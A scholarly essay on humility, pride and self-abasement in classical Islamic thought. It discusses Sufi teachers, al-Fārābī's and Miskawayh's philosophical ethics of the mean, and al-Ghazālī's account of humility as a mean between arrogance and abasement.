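Khalil concludes that humility is unique among the virtues. An honest man can say that he is honest and still be honest, and a generous man can even boast of his generosity and still be generous, but a man who claims to be humble no longer is. This is convincing as an account of boasting. Khalil also argues that a person cannot even be aware of his humility without losing it, which is more doubtful. Someone may notice that he minds correction less than he did last year without ranking himself above anybody. If this were impossible, al-Muḥāsibī's tests would be pointless, because ʿAbd Allāh ibn Salām picked up the firewood to learn something about himself, and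 the result might have been favourable. In a note to his later essay, Khalil makes a weaker claim that seems right. He accepts that people can recognise their efforts and perhaps some traces of the virtue, but holds that they cannot know they have it perfectly, since humility includes the suspicion that some pride remains hidden.

Someone who keeps checking himself for pride also has the problem of always thinking about himself. Dhū l-Nūn (d. 859), an early Egyptian mystic, advised anyone who wanted humility to look at the majesty of God instead. When a disciple complained that he was nothing, a later master, al-Darqāwī (d. 1823), told him to say "Allāh" rather than "I am nothing" or "I am something". Both masters begin with God's greatness, whereas al-Muḥāsibī's method begins with the servant's smallness. The two approaches can work together, but a person prone to self-loathing would be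 safer beginning with God's greatness.

Al-Junayd went further, saying that for the people of God's oneness (tawḥīd), humility is pride. Al-Ghazālī tentatively explained that someone who humbles himself first affirms that he has a self and then lowers it. A person absorbed in God's oneness does not affirm a self at all, so he has nothing to lower or raise. On this view, the pride lies in counting oneself as a second reality beside God, even before any comparison with other people. The poet Rūmī (d. 1273) later argued that even the words "I am God's servant" assert two existences, God's and the speaker's.

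The saying removes the basis of al-Muḥāsibī's argument, which requires an owner and someone he owns. Many theologians distrusted such language because it seemed to erase the distinction between God and His creatures, on which the religion depends. Sufis who used it usually replied that the distinction is real for anyone who has not passed beyond it, and that nobody does so without first learning to serve. Al-Junayd did not offer the paradox as a rule for dealing with other people, and when asked about tawāḍuʿ on another occasion, he said it meant compassion and gentleness towards one's fellow creatures.

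## Al-Fārābī and Miskawayh: humility among the philosophers' virtues

While Sufi teachers were collecting sayings about humility, other Muslims were reading Greek ethics. Translators had put Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* into Arabic by about the second half of the ninth century. Excerpts from Plato's *Republic* and several short treatises of uncertain authorship also circulated. *An ancient virtue and its heirs* (Vasalou 2017) traces the Greek virtue of greatness of soul through the Arabic books that drew on this material. Aristotle's list of virtues did not include humility, so a Muslim philosopher who adopted his scheme had to decide whether to add it. Al-Fārābī added it in a single line, while Miskawayh left it out, although he expected a good man to be humble.

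### Three powers, four virtues and the mean

The scheme combined several Greek ideas. Plato divided the soul into three powers: reason, the irascible power (the source of anger) and appetite, which desires food, sex and other pleasures. In the Arabic version, wisdom is the virtue of reason, courage of the irascible power and temperance of appetite. Justice results when a soul has all three. Philosophers then grouped many more lesser virtues under these four, a practice that Vasalou associates with the Stoics.

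The idea that a virtue is a mean between two vices, one of excess and one of deficiency, comes from Aristotle. In *The Political Writings*, translated by Charles Butterworth, al-Fārābī distinguishes a fixed mean from a relative one. Six is always the mean between ten and two, but the right amount of food is different for a boy and for a man who works hard all day. Good conduct is relative in the same way. How angry a person should be, for example, depends on whom he is angry with, the reason, the time and the place. People acquire virtues much as they acquire good handwriting, through repeated good practice.

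Miskawayh compared virtue to the centre of a circle. *An Anthology of Philosophy in Persia* (Nasr and Aminrazavi, 2008) reprints Constantine Zurayk's translation of the relevant chapter. A circle has one centre and endlessly many other points, just as there is one right course and no limit to the wrong ones. The two ends of a straight line drawn through the centre stand for the two vices furthest from the virtue. Four virtues therefore give eight principal vices, which he calls diseases of the soul.

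| Virtue | Power of the soul | Vices on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | Reason | Ignorance and stupidity |
| Courage | The irascible power | Recklessness and cowardice |
| Temperance | Appetite | Profligacy and frigidity |
| Justice | All three together | Tyranny and servility |

### Al-Fārābī's line on humility

Al-Fārābī (d. 950) was more interested in politics than in private morals. His *Selected Aphorisms* contains 96 short paragraphs for statesmen, who in his view should do for souls what physicians do for bodies. In the eighteenth, among examples such as courage and liberality, he places humility (tawāḍuʿ) between arrogance (takabbur) and takhāsus. Vasalou translates takhāsus as "abjectness or self-abasement", and Butterworth as "disparagement or familiarity". Vasalou's translation is probably closer. The root means to be base or paltry, and the word has the same grammatical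 pattern as tawāḍuʿ, so it suggests someone who makes himself out to be worthless.

This is the earliest known Arabic statement that sets humility between two named vices. Earlier writers had remarked in passing that good qualities of this kind could be overdone or underdone, and Abū Saʿīd's description of the Prophet as humble "without abasement" had implied that a person could go too low. The Sufis' warnings about false humility mostly concerned people who looked humbler than they were, but in al-Fārābī's scheme even a sincere man is at fault if he lowers himself further than he should.

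Al-Fārābī does not explain how far that is, but his account of the relative mean indicates what to consider: the person acting, the recipient, the purpose, the time and the place. The scholar who gives up his seat to a poor man and then to a governor makes the same gesture twice, but it may be right in one case and wrong in the other, since the recipient is different and the purpose may be too. Motive, which al-ʿAskarī left out of his distinction between humility and abasement, therefore helps determine the mean.

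In the same aphorism, al-Fārābī places respectfulness between haughtiness and self-abasement, and friendliness between surliness and flattery. He does not say how respectfulness differs from humility, and the two seem to overlap. But treating flattery separately is helpful, because the scholar might bow to the governor exactly as low as he should and still flatter him in what he says about the unjust ruling.

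According to al-Fārābī, the governor of the city, or the king, works out the mean in actions and moral habits, as a physician works out the right diet for a patient. Taken literally, this makes the governor the judge of how much deference the scholar owes him. Al-Fārābī had in mind a ruler who understands souls, not just any officeholder. In another work, *On the Perfect State*, he requires the ruler to be great-souled, fond of honour and above everything ugly and base. The *Aphorisms* gives no guidance on when a subject should stop deferring to a ruler who has only the fondness for honour.

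### Greatness of soul in Miskawayh

Miskawayh (d. 1030) had firsthand experience of court life. Bayram (2021), in *Individual and Social Dimensions of Ibn Miskawayh's Notion of Justice*, records that he was born in Rayy, in Iran, and worked as a librarian and secretary under the Buyids, the dynasty that ruled Baghdad while the caliphs kept their title. He also wrote a long history covering both past rulers and those he had observed. In the prologue to Günther and El Jamouhi (2021), *Islamic Ethics as Educational Discourse*, Gerhard Endress writes that Miskawayh looked to philosophy for a universal morality not limited by dogma or legal casuistry. His *Refinement of Character* became the most celebrated handbook of philosophical ethics in Arabic.

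Miskawayh's *Tahdhīb al-akhlāq* lists six virtues under wisdom, twelve under temperance and eight under courage, and humility is not among them. Miskawayh could hardly have overlooked it, since al-Fārābī had included it, as had Miskawayh's teacher, the Christian philosopher Yaḥyā ibn ʿAdī, in a handbook with the same title. The first virtue Miskawayh lists under courage is greatness of soul (*kibar al-nafs*), whose name comes from the same root as *kibr*, pride.

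Greatness of soul, which the English translator renders as "pride", comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The great-souled man thinks himself worthy of great things and is worthy of them. Someone who thinks so without deserving it is a fool. Someone who deserves little and knows it is sensible but not great-souled, just as small people may be neat and well proportioned but, Aristotle thinks, cannot be beautiful. The great things are chiefly honours, which Aristotle considers the best of external goods. The great-souled man accepts them with moderate pleasure, as no more than his due, and many modern readers have found him insufferable.

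Miskawayh defines a great-souled person as someone who disdains what is insignificant, can bear both honour and dishonour, and always judges himself worthy of great things and deserves them. The final condition depends on one Arabic word, istiḥqāq, "deserving". Vasalou notes that another edition has istikhfāf, "making light of", which would mean that he thinks himself worthy of great things but cares little for them. She prefers "deserving" because the same word occurs in the Arabic Aristotle and in one of the short Greek treatises. The choice matters for humility because, without the requirement that he deserve great things, nothing in the definition would separate a great-souled man from a conceited one who pretends to be indifferent.

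The ability to bear dishonour is the part of the definition most relevant to abasement. A man who can take a governor's slights without much distress has less reason to flatter him. Miskawayh is also stricter than Aristotle about honour. In *The Scattered and the Gathered*, a book of answers to questions from the writer al-Tawḥīdī, he calls it a vice to love or seek honour. A man should not care if other people fail to notice his merit, although Miskawayh adds that virtues shine like the sun and seldom stay hidden. He makes an exception for the young, whom a teacher may encourage with praise until they learn to value good conduct for itself.

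### Conceit, boasting and the humble good man

Miskawayh discusses conceit (ʿujb, which Zurayk translates as "vanity") among the causes of anger. He defines it as a person's false belief that he deserves a rank he does not. Al-Muḥāsibī stressed that the conceited man forgets God, whereas Miskawayh treats conceit primarily as a mistake. By this definition, a person who rightly ranks himself highly is not conceited.

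He offers two remedies. A person who knows himself should be aware of his many faults. He should also realise that virtue is divided among human beings, so that nobody becomes complete without the virtues of others. The second remedy is more original, because it does not require a gifted man to think badly of himself. A great scholar may be hopeless with money and short-tempered with children, and may depend every day on people who are better at both. Even if he judges his scholarship accurately, he has no grounds for looking down on them.

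Some haughty people know exactly what they have but overrate its importance, since it is usually wealth or something else that a fool could equally well own. Miskawayh treats boasting in a similar way. In one of his stories, a chief claims to be superior to a philosopher's slave. The slave replies that the beauty of the chief's horse belongs to the horse, the beauty of his clothes to the clothes, and the merit of his ancestors to his ancestors, and asks what that leaves. In another, a philosopher visiting a rich man's splendid house needs to spit and spits in the owner's face, explaining that he could find nothing uglier in the house. In both stories, as in the Sufi sayings in favour of pride towards the rich, money and birth earn no deference. The slave makes this point without cruelty, while the philosopher's insult is much harsher than anything in those sayings.

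In a passage of the *Refinement* that Vasalou quotes, Miskawayh describes a good man as behaving humbly towards everyone and honouring everyone he associates with. "Everyone" presumably includes governors and rich men as well as the poor. Aristotle's great-souled man, by contrast, deliberately acts grandly towards the eminent, which is close to the advice of Yaḥyā b. Muʿādh and Ibn al-Mubārak. Miskawayh also prescribes humility as a penance. A man who suspects himself of unjustified anger should, he says, humble himself before someone he knows to be good but has not previously treated humbly, or endure an insolent person's abuse, or vow to give a sum in alms.

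Miskawayh never explains why humility, which he wanted in every good man, is missing from his table of virtues. He may have taken the table from Greek sources that did not include it. Or he may have thought humility needed no separate entry, because someone who judges his own rank correctly, does not crave honour and sees how much he owes to others will already behave humbly.

### Can a great-souled man find fault with himself?

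Vasalou argues that greatness of soul fits awkwardly with the rest of Miskawayh's ethics. A great-souled man has to judge that he deserves great things, yet Miskawayh tells anyone who knows his own soul to consider how many faults it has, which seems to leave little room for a favourable verdict. Vasalou finds stronger evidence in Miskawayh's answers to al-Tawḥīdī, which discuss the great-spirited man (kabīr al-himma). The *Refinement* lists this man's virtue separately, as the strength to endure good fortune, bad fortune and even the pains of dying. He belittles the virtues he has because he aspires to something beyond them, and any level he reaches is trifling beside what lies above it. Human limitations keep everyone from the top, so moral greatness becomes something to aim at rather than something a person could find in himself. Vasalou concludes that Aristotle's virtue of greatness of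 soul has at best an ambivalent place in Miskawayh's thought. The strain is greater in al-Ghazālī, whose great-souled man delights in the grandeur of his own soul.

Miskawayh's advice on keeping the soul healthy supports her reading, since much of it concerns looking for one's own defects. The physician Galen had recommended asking a virtuous friend to point them out, and pressing him if he politely claimed to see none. Miskawayh thinks there is no hope of finding such a friend and that an enemy would be more useful. He prefers the practice of al-Kindī, the first Arab philosopher, who advised people to use their acquaintances as mirrors. Whenever they see someone else do wrong, they should reproach themselves as if they had done it, and at the end of each day and night they should review all their actions.

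The remark about faults is weaker evidence than the passage on great spirit, because Miskawayh offers it as a remedy for conceit, and advice for conceited people may not apply to everyone. But even in the passage on great spirit, he compares a man's virtues with perfection, not with other people's virtues or with the honours they offer him. A physician may know that she is the best in her city and still think that she knows very little compared with what there is to know. She can accept the post of chief physician as her due and keep studying. If Miskawayh had something like this in mind, the two attitudes are compatible, although he does not say so. His great-spirited man cannot be content with his own goodness, whereas Aristotle's great-souled man appears to be, though Vasalou acknowledges that some scholars deny this of Aristotle's man.

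### Abasement as a failure of courage

Miskawayh explains abasement in his discussions of courage and justice. He cannot explain it as too much humility, because he does not treat humility as a mean.

Miskawayh describes anger as a boiling of the heart's blood in a passion for revenge. A coward's blood stays still when it ought to be stirred, which leaves him at the mercy of low people and of his own relatives and children. He becomes subservient to everyone and accepts every humiliation and wrong. He listens to the vilest insults, endures scandal that touches his family, and cannot disdain what free men disdain. Miskawayh attributes this behavior to a lack of spirit rather than an excess of a good quality, though much of it could pass for extreme humility from the outside.

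A timid person who mistakes his timidity for humility is likely to choose the wrong cure. Miskawayh compares the coward's irascible power to a fire that has nearly gone out and needs someone to blow on it. He mentions a philosopher who went to sea in storms to train himself to be steady. He also suggests that a coward might get into some quarrels, provided that he picks them with people who cannot harm him and stops once he has become brave, so that he does not become a bully. Al-Muḥāsibī's pupils, by contrast, were to accept correction and take on menial work, which is good advice for a proud man but would make a coward worse.

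The difficulty is that Miskawayh also admires people who put up with insults. He tells anyone who has been wronged to consider whether revenge would do him more harm than bearing the wrong, and calls such restraint the essence of magnanimity. He relates that King Alexander pardoned a rebel who had ravaged his lands and was brought before him. When one of the company said, "If I were you, I would have killed him," Alexander replied that since he was not the speaker, he would not. A coward would also have let the rebel go, but only because he is unable to object to anything, whereas Alexander had thought about it and could have done otherwise.

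This is close to al-ʿAskarī's test of power, except that Miskawayh locates the inability in the soul rather than in the relation between the two people. The change helps with the prisoner whom soldiers push to his knees, since he may be very brave. Miskawayh's portrait of a domestic tyrant is consistent with this. The man beats his slaves, servants and womenfolk, who are afraid to resist and who confess to things they never did in order to calm him. Miskawayh condemns the tyrant at length but does not criticize the people who submit.

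Another of Miskawayh's examples is less convincing. To show that training makes insults easy to bear, he points to slaves with abusive masters, who learn to laugh among themselves at what they hear and carry on cheerfully with their work. He recommends their composure to his readers. But these slaves had no choice, and a person who has stopped minding abuse because he could not escape it looks much like the coward who listens to every insult. The example shows that people can get used to being insulted, though Miskawayh does not ask here whether they should.

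### Abasement as a failure of justice

Miskawayh places justice between tyranny, which he explains as inflicting injustice, and servility, which he explains as suffering it. Aristotle had also placed just action between doing injustice and suffering it, but he held that a person can suffer injustice without having any vice. Miskawayh counts servility among the diseases of the soul, so he must mean a settled readiness to accept less than one's due rather than simply being wronged. On this view, justice forbids taking more than one's share, but it is also owed to oneself, so a man who always lets others take his share fails in justice rather than showing generosity.

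Injustice can also occur inside a single soul. Bayram quotes Miskawayh's description of the truly just man as one who harmonises all his faculties so that none exceeds another. Reason should be in charge, with anger and appetite as its servants. In the chapter on the soul's health, Miskawayh warns against dwelling on past pleasures or on the glory of authority, because a person who does so begins to want them again and uses his intelligence to get them. He writes that anyone who makes reason serve its own slaves commits the greatest injustice towards himself. The description also fits flatterers, although Miskawayh is not discussing them. A scholar who finds elegant words for a ruling that he knows to be unjust has already become servile inwardly before he speaks, because he is using his learning to serve his fear or his ambition.

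Miskawayh also describes buffoons, who abase themselves for gain rather than out of fear. They let people mock them, and mock others a little in order to be mocked more, for the sake of a laugh and some small favour. They earn their living by humiliation and do not mind it. The free and virtuous man thinks too highly of himself and his honour to expose them to insolent people, and would not sell them for all the treasures of kings. The penance for anger also involves seeking out an insolent person and enduring his abuse, but the penitent does this to correct a fault rather than for pay. Al-Fārābī's account of the mean would lead one to expect the purpose to matter in this way.

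Miskawayh quotes Socrates as having more hope for a ship in a storm than for an angry man, because entreaty, advice and submission only fuel his rage. Someone who flatters and grovels before a furious governor may therefore lose his dignity and still come to harm.

Miskawayh's account covers people who lower themselves out of fear or for gain. It is less suited to a man who has neither motive but sincerely believes that everyone deserves more than he does, and so gives way to them all. Al-Fārābī could say that such a man is too low. Aristotle would call him small-souled, because he claims less than he is worth. Miskawayh gives opposing vices only for the four main virtues, so he has no name for the mistake of underestimating what one deserves. He could call the man servile, but that describes what the man puts up with, not the mistake that leads him to it. Naṣīr al-Dīn al-Ṭūsī (d. 1274),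 who reworked the *Refinement* in Persian as *The Nasirean Ethics*, added humility to the virtues under courage, in the same list as greatness of soul.

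## Al-Ghazālī's definition of humility as a mean

Al-Ghazālī, who wrote a famous attack on philosophy, had read both the philosophers and the Sufis. The second half of his largest work, *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, deals with the inner life, and Book 29 covers pride and conceit. Most of Book 29 explains how to treat pride. Near the end of the part on pride, he takes up a scheme that al-Fārābī had stated in one line, which places humility between arrogance and self-abasement, and gives an example of a man who has lowered himself too far. Mohammed Rustom translated the book as *Al-Ghazali on the Condemnation of Pride and Self-Admiration* (2018). Fazl-ul-Karim's abridged English version, Ghazzali's *Revival of Religious Learnings*, cuts the passage on the mean to a few lines and omits the example.

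### Pride needs someone to look down on

For al-Ghazālī, pride (kibr), the feeling behind proud behaviour (takabbur), involves a proud person, someone he considers beneath him, and a quality that he thinks makes him superior. Conceit does not require another person, as al-Muḥāsibī had taught. *Shame as Virtue and Pride as Vice* (Garner 2022) quotes al-Ghazālī's remark that a man God had created alone could be conceited but would hardly be proud.

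A person can know that she has a good quality without being proud. A mathematics teacher, for example, may recognize that she knows more mathematics than her pupils. She becomes proud when she dwells on this thought with pleasure and concludes that she is a greater person than they are.

People can direct their pride at God, at His prophets or at one another. Pride towards God is the worst, and al-Ghazālī's examples are Pharaoh and Nimrod, the king who wanted to fight God. When Moses called on Pharaoh to believe, Pharaoh consulted his minister Haman, who told him that he was a lord whom people worshipped and would become a slave who worshipped someone else if he believed.

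Pride towards prophets is less extreme than pride towards God, since the people guilty of it may accept that there is a God but cannot bear to obey a man like themselves. The leaders of Quraysh, the Prophet's own tribe, also objected to his poor followers, such as the freed slave Bilāl, and asked how they could sit with him while such lowly people were sitting round him.

Al-Ghazālī gives two reasons why pride towards ordinary people is also a sin against God. The first is that greatness belongs to God, so a proud man resembles a slave who puts on the king's crown and sits on his throne. The people he despises are also God's servants, and whoever humiliates a king's officers defies the king. The second is that a proud man will not accept the truth from someone he looks down on. When the Prophet told a man to eat with his right hand, for example, the man replied that he could not, although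 only pride was stopping him.

Al-Ghazālī names much the same qualities that make people proud as al-Muḥāsibī does, but he also distinguishes two kinds of learning. Knowledge of oneself and of God makes a person humbler, whereas medicine, mathematics, poetry and even law are technical skills and can easily make him vain. Anyone can become proud, however. Ḥudhayfa, a companion of the Prophet, once led the prayer and afterwards told the congregation to find another imam, because it had crossed his mind that there was no better man among them.

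### A cure by knowledge and action

The treatment begins with knowing what a human being is and what God is. Al-Ghazālī describes the course of a human life, following a passage of the Qurʾan that asks what God created man from (Q 80:17–22). Man was nothing for a long time, then earth and a drop of semen, and at first he could not see, hear or speak. While he lives, the humours of his body conflict and he falls ill against his will. He cannot secure his own good or keep harm away. After death he loses all his powers, his corpse stinks, and worms eat it. It would be better for him to remain dust, which people can at least make into pots and buildings, but God will raise him and call him to account. Al-Ghazālī concludes that anyone who knows this origin knows that he is fit only for disgrace.

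Al-Ghazālī then gives a remedy for each source of pride. A man proud of his family should imagine his great ancestor telling him that the honour was the ancestor's, and that he is only a worm from the ancestor's urine. A strong man should remember that he cannot recover what a fly has taken from him, and that an ant in his ear may kill him. A rich man should remember that the house he is proud of may fall down. A scholar should reflect that God is far less patient with him than with the ignorant, because he sins knowingly.

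These arguments are of uneven quality. The ones about ancestors and houses are good, because they show that what a man is proud of is not really his own or will not last. The argument from disgust at the body instead applies to everyone equally, since the cobbler, the scholar and the governor all began as a drop of semen and will all end as food for worms. It takes away a man's reason for feeling superior without giving him a reason to feel inferior to anyone except God.

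The patient must act as humble people do, because knowledge alone is not enough. Al-Ghazālī explains the postures of Muslim prayer in this way, saying that the Arabs were too haughty to bow their heads to anyone, so God ordered them to bow and prostrate themselves several times a day.

### Five tests for hidden pride

A man who has followed the treatment may wrongly think he is cured, so al-Ghazālī sets him five tests. In each test, the sign of pride is that he finds the task hard.

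Al-Ghazālī says a person should accept a friend's opinion in an argument when the friend is right, and give his companions the better places at gatherings. He should accept a poor man's invitation, go to the market on errands for friends and relatives, and carry their shopping home as well as his own. He should also wear ordinary clothes. Several of these practices come from al-Muḥāsibī, as does the story of ʿAbd Allāh ibn Salām and his firewood.

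The test of clothing also distinguishes ostentation from pride. A man who minds plain clothes only when other people can see him is ostentatious, while one who minds them when he is alone is proud. The caliph ʿUmar b. ʿAbd al-ʿAzīz used to wear a coarse garment at night, when nobody was there to admire him for it.

All five tests are for pride, so a servile man would pass them easily. He takes the worst seat, runs errands, carries other people's bags and gives way in arguments, perhaps even when his friend is wrong. A patient who practised until none of this was hard for him could pass every test and still be servile. Al-Ghazālī discusses this problem directly after the tests.

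### The scholar and the cobbler

Al-Ghazālī writes that humility, like other traits of character, has two extremes and a middle. He calls the upper extreme takabbur (pride) and the lower one takhāsus and madhalla, both of which mean abasing oneself. Among equals, he says, a man who pushes ahead is proud and a man who hangs back is humble, because the humble man has put down something of the rank he deserves. He is playing on the root of tawāḍuʿ, which means "to put down", but he is also defining humility as taking somewhat less than one's due.

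Al-Ghazālī's example of taking far too little is a scholar who gives up his seat to a visiting cobbler. When the cobbler leaves, the scholar straightens the cobbler's sandals and follows him to the door of the house. Al-Ghazālī does not admire the scholar for this, because he has abased himself. Such attentions are proper towards his peers and people close to his rank.

The scholar should still stand to greet the cobbler, talk to him cheerfully, ask him questions gently, accept his invitations and make an effort to help him with what he needs. He must not despise the cobbler or think himself better. He should fear more for himself than for his visitor, because he does not know how his own life will end. Even Fazl-ul-Karim's short version keeps this last point, as a warning against contempt for any man of the market.

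Al-Ghazālī would therefore approve of how the scholar at the beginning of this history stood up for a poor man and listened to him with lowered eyes. He would probably think it excessive that the scholar also gave the man his seat, unless the man was learned.

Birgivi, a sixteenth-century Ottoman moralist, was stricter than al-Ghazālī. In *On Arrogance and Humility* (2015), an English extract from his work, he says that the wise do wrong if they stand up to greet a coarse and ignorant man who comes into their company, offer him the best place and see him to the door. Al-Ghazālī, by contrast, counts standing up among the courtesies the cobbler should receive. Birgivi allows an exception for a student before his teacher, since he thinks only knowledge is worth begging for.

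Al-Ghazālī considers leaning towards fawning less serious than leaning towards pride. He compares the two faults to wastefulness and miserliness, which are both wrong, although people think better of a spendthrift than of a miser. This fits the rest of Book 29, in which pride shuts people out of Paradise but fawning, such as straightening a cobbler's sandals, does not send anyone to hell.

Al-Ghazālī also explains how a person can tell that he has reached the mean. As long as humble behaviour is a burden to him, he is only forcing himself, because someone who has a character trait acts on it easily. But if it becomes so easy that keeping his proper rank is a burden and he begins to enjoy fawning, he has passed the mean. He must then raise himself again, al-Ghazālī says, because a believer may not humiliate himself. For this he relies on the short form of the Prophet's saying, as a rule about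 demeanour, and leaves out the explanation about trials too heavy to bear.

Vasalou observes that the lower vice in this passage concerns outward behaviour, and that al-Ghazālī nowhere suggests that a person could think too poorly of himself. She is right about opinions of oneself, since the scholar's fault is what he does with the seat and the sandals, and he would not have been wrong to believe the cobbler closer to God. But the man who has come to enjoy fawning also has an inner fault, which lies in what he enjoys and does not depend on how highly he thinks of himself.

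### What fixes a person's due?

Within a few lines, al-Ghazālī describes humility in two ways that do not obviously agree. He says that the humble man takes less than he deserves, but also that God approves of justice, which means giving everyone his due. A scholar who sits below his equals gives himself less than his due, so he seems both humble and unjust. Miskawayh could have raised this objection, since he counted a settled readiness to accept less than one's due as a vice.

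A rank is mainly a claim on other people's behaviour, and someone can give up a claim without wronging anyone, just as a creditor does not wrong himself by forgiving a friend's debt. Justice would then forbid the scholar to give others less than they are due, and humility would lead him to ask for less than he is entitled to. This explains how he behaves among his equals. But if he may give up his place to a colleague, it is hard to see why he may not give it up to anyone he likes, including a cobbler.

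There has to be a limit on how much a person may give up, and al-Ghazālī says that people learn it from religious law and from custom. Custom is a reasonable guide here because the meaning of a gesture of respect depends on how people in a given place understand it. A cobbler in eleventh-century Baghdad would not have felt slighted if a scholar failed to see to his sandals, and might well have been embarrassed if the scholar had done so.

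But custom also ranks cobblers near the bottom, for reasons that have little to do with their merits. The leaders of Quraysh were following custom when they refused to sit with Bilāl, and al-Ghazālī condemns them for pride, so custom cannot be the final standard. Perhaps he meant that custom may determine who receives which ceremony, while the law forbids contempt regardless of custom. His list of courtesies supports this reading. Accepting the cobbler's invitation and helping him with his needs benefit the cobbler, and no difference of rank excuses the scholar from them.

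Al-Ghazālī's own book contains harder cases for his definition. He reports that a paralysed beggar came to the Prophet's door during a meal. The people there were repelled by him, but the Prophet let him in, sat him on his own thigh and told him to eat. The Prophet was a ruler as well as a messenger of God, and the beggar ranked lower than any cobbler. If giving up a seat to a tradesman is abasement, then seating the beggar on his thigh should be a greater abasement.

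The best defence is that the beggar needed the gesture. The others were shrinking from him, and an ordinary polite greeting would not have undone that, whereas the cobbler gains little from having someone walk behind him to the door. Al-Fārābī's relative mean can account for this difference better than a fixed table of ranks, which cannot account for it at all, because the mean depends on the recipient, the purpose and the occasion. Al-Ghazālī does not say that a gesture's usefulness affects how far one may lower oneself, but without some such principle his rule would condemn the conduct that he tells his readers to imitate.

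### Abasement and weak anger

Book 29 describes a man who reaches abasement by practising humility for too long. Many servile people have never practised humility, and al-Ghazālī accounts for them in an earlier book of the *Revival*, on training the soul. There he follows the philosophers in deriving courage from the power of anger when reason governs it. Too much of this power produces boastfulness, pride and conceit. Too little produces lowliness (mahāna), abasement (dhilla), a panicky lack of endurance, meanness and smallness of soul. It also produces a shrinking from what is rightly due, which may well mean a reluctance to claim one's own rights.

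This is close to Miskawayh's portrait of the coward. The humble man and the timid man both take less than they could claim, so al-ʿAskarī's distinction between humility and incapacity remains useful. Al-Ghazālī's rule about cobblers does not use that distinction, since a scholar who escorts a cobbler to the door is capable of staying in his seat.

Someone who has become too fond of fawning can stop and return to his normal place. The timid man needs more spirit, as Miskawayh saw, and most of Book 29 would not help him, because it is meant to correct a high opinion of himself that he does not hold.

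### Delight in one's own grandeur

*The Scale of Action*, which scholars usually date before the *Revival*, has a very different tone. Following Miskawayh, al-Ghazālī places greatness of soul (kibar al-nafs) under courage. He defines it as the virtue that lets a person judge himself worthy of grand things while despising them, "out of delight in the value and grandeur of his soul", in Vasalou's translation. Such a person takes little pleasure in great honours from scholars and none in honours from contemptible people or in anything that comes to him by luck.

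The *Scale* also counts dignity (waqār) as a virtue and defines it as giving one's soul the status it deserves because one knows its worth. Humility is one of the two vices opposed to it.

| Where | Too high | Right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scale of Action*, on dignity | Pride | Dignity (waqār) | Humility (tawāḍuʿ) |
| *Scale of Action*, on greatness of soul | Arrogance | Greatness of soul | Smallness of soul |
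| *Revival*, on training the soul | Pride | Greatness of soul | Smallness of soul |
| *Revival*, Book 29 | Arrogance | Humility (tawāḍuʿ) | Abasement (takhāsus, madhalla) |

Humility moves from the last column to the middle one, but its meaning may have changed less than the table suggests. In Book 29, the humble man takes somewhat less than he deserves. In the *Scale*, someone who takes exactly what he deserves has dignity, so anyone who takes less misses the mean. Al-Ghazālī may have held throughout that humility means taking a little less than one deserves, and changed his mind only about whether this is good. Vasalou notes that he seems to praise humility in passing even in the *Scale*.

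She argues that the great-souled man of the *Scale* cannot be reconciled with the *Revival*, and that al-Ghazālī never mentions the difficulty. The *Revival* teaches the believer to regard himself with contempt. Al-Ghazālī quotes with approval a saying that a believer's standing with God rises as his standing in his own eyes falls, and another in which God tells people that they have worth with Him only while they assign themselves none. He also uses the name of the virtue, kibar al-nafs, for a vice. He warns that people who grow indignant at a sinner on God's behalf are often really moved by kibar al-nafs and a presumptuous confidence in their own piety.

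Vasalou argues against resolving the conflict by saying that al-Ghazālī changed his mind between the two works, because greatness of soul is still on the list of virtues in the *Revival*. Her argument depends on a correction to the text, however. The printed edition has kasr, "breaking", where she reads kibar, "greatness", and breaking the self would also be a plausible Sufi virtue. Garner defends the correction by pointing out that the same list includes smallness of soul as the opposing vice. This is a strong argument, since smallness is the natural opposite of greatness and would be an odd opposite of breaking.

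Another explanation is that Book 29 prescribes a remedy for a vice rather than a standard for everyone. Al-Ghazālī held, as Aristotle had, that someone with a vice may have to lean towards the opposite extreme to recover. Vasalou accepts that this explains some of the harshness, but not all of it, because the objections to self-esteem rest on doctrines that al-Ghazālī states throughout the *Revival*. He believed that God creates every human act and the strength and will behind it. On this view, a worshipper proud of his prayers is like someone who has opened a treasury and forgotten who gave him the key. Al-Ghazālī also belonged to the Ashʿarite school of theology, which rejected the idea that people could deserve a reward from God as a matter of objective moral right.

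Vasalou's explanation is that books about character had looser standards than works of theology. Their writers wanted to pass on the wisdom they had received, and did not check that all of it was consistent. Al-Ṭūsī says in the *Nasirean Ethics* that he is reporting the views of philosophers without deciding which are true. Vasalou admits that this explanation is harder to believe of al-Ghazālī, who usually examined philosophers with great care.

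The conflict is narrower than her contrast suggests, because the two works largely agree about honour. The great-souled man cares little for it, and in the *Revival* al-Ghazālī describes the pursuit of status as an attempt to take possession of people's hearts and make slaves of free men. Al-Ghazālī also allows some favourable judgements about oneself. He says that a man who values his learning is not conceited if he fears losing it, or if he is glad of it as a gift from God. He becomes conceited when he enjoys it as his own property and feels secure in it. The great-souled man could avoid conceit by remembering that his greatness came from God, although the definition does not require him to.

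Garner cites a passage on poverty in which al-Ghazālī grants that some people are superior to others, as the learned are to the ignorant and the obedient to the disobedient. But a person may think himself superior only if it is true and he knows it, and he cannot be certain because the truth depends on how his life will end. An unbeliever may die a believer, and a believer may lose his faith. For the same reason, al-Ghazālī writes elsewhere in the *Revival* that nobody should rejoice in his own perfection in this world. Other passages in the *Scale* about joy in the soul's beauty describe what happens after death, when the soul can no longer lose that beauty. Greatness of soul is therefore a virtue that hardly anyone alive could be entitled to exercise, and al-Ghazālī should have said so when he listed it as a virtue.

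### Can someone fit only for disgrace have dignity?

Al-Ghazālī's cure for pride creates a problem for his definition of humility. The cure is to reflect that a human being begins as semen, ends as food for worms, and is fit for nothing but disgrace. If so, no treatment is too low for him, and the scholar who straightened the cobbler's sandals lowered himself no further than he deserved. But al-Ghazālī says the scholar went too far, so his lower limit for humility must have come from somewhere other than this cure.

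Al-Ghazālī makes two comparisons, which partly explains why Ashʿarite doubts about desert do not undermine his definition of humility as a mean. A human being has nothing of his own compared with God, who exists of Himself, but a scholar compared with a cobbler has a place that law and custom give him. The scholar can therefore have a claim to a certain seat, as he can to his wages, without having any claim on God. Khalil makes a similar division when he writes that humility towards God may approach self-abasement, while humility towards other people requires only that one not feel superior to them.

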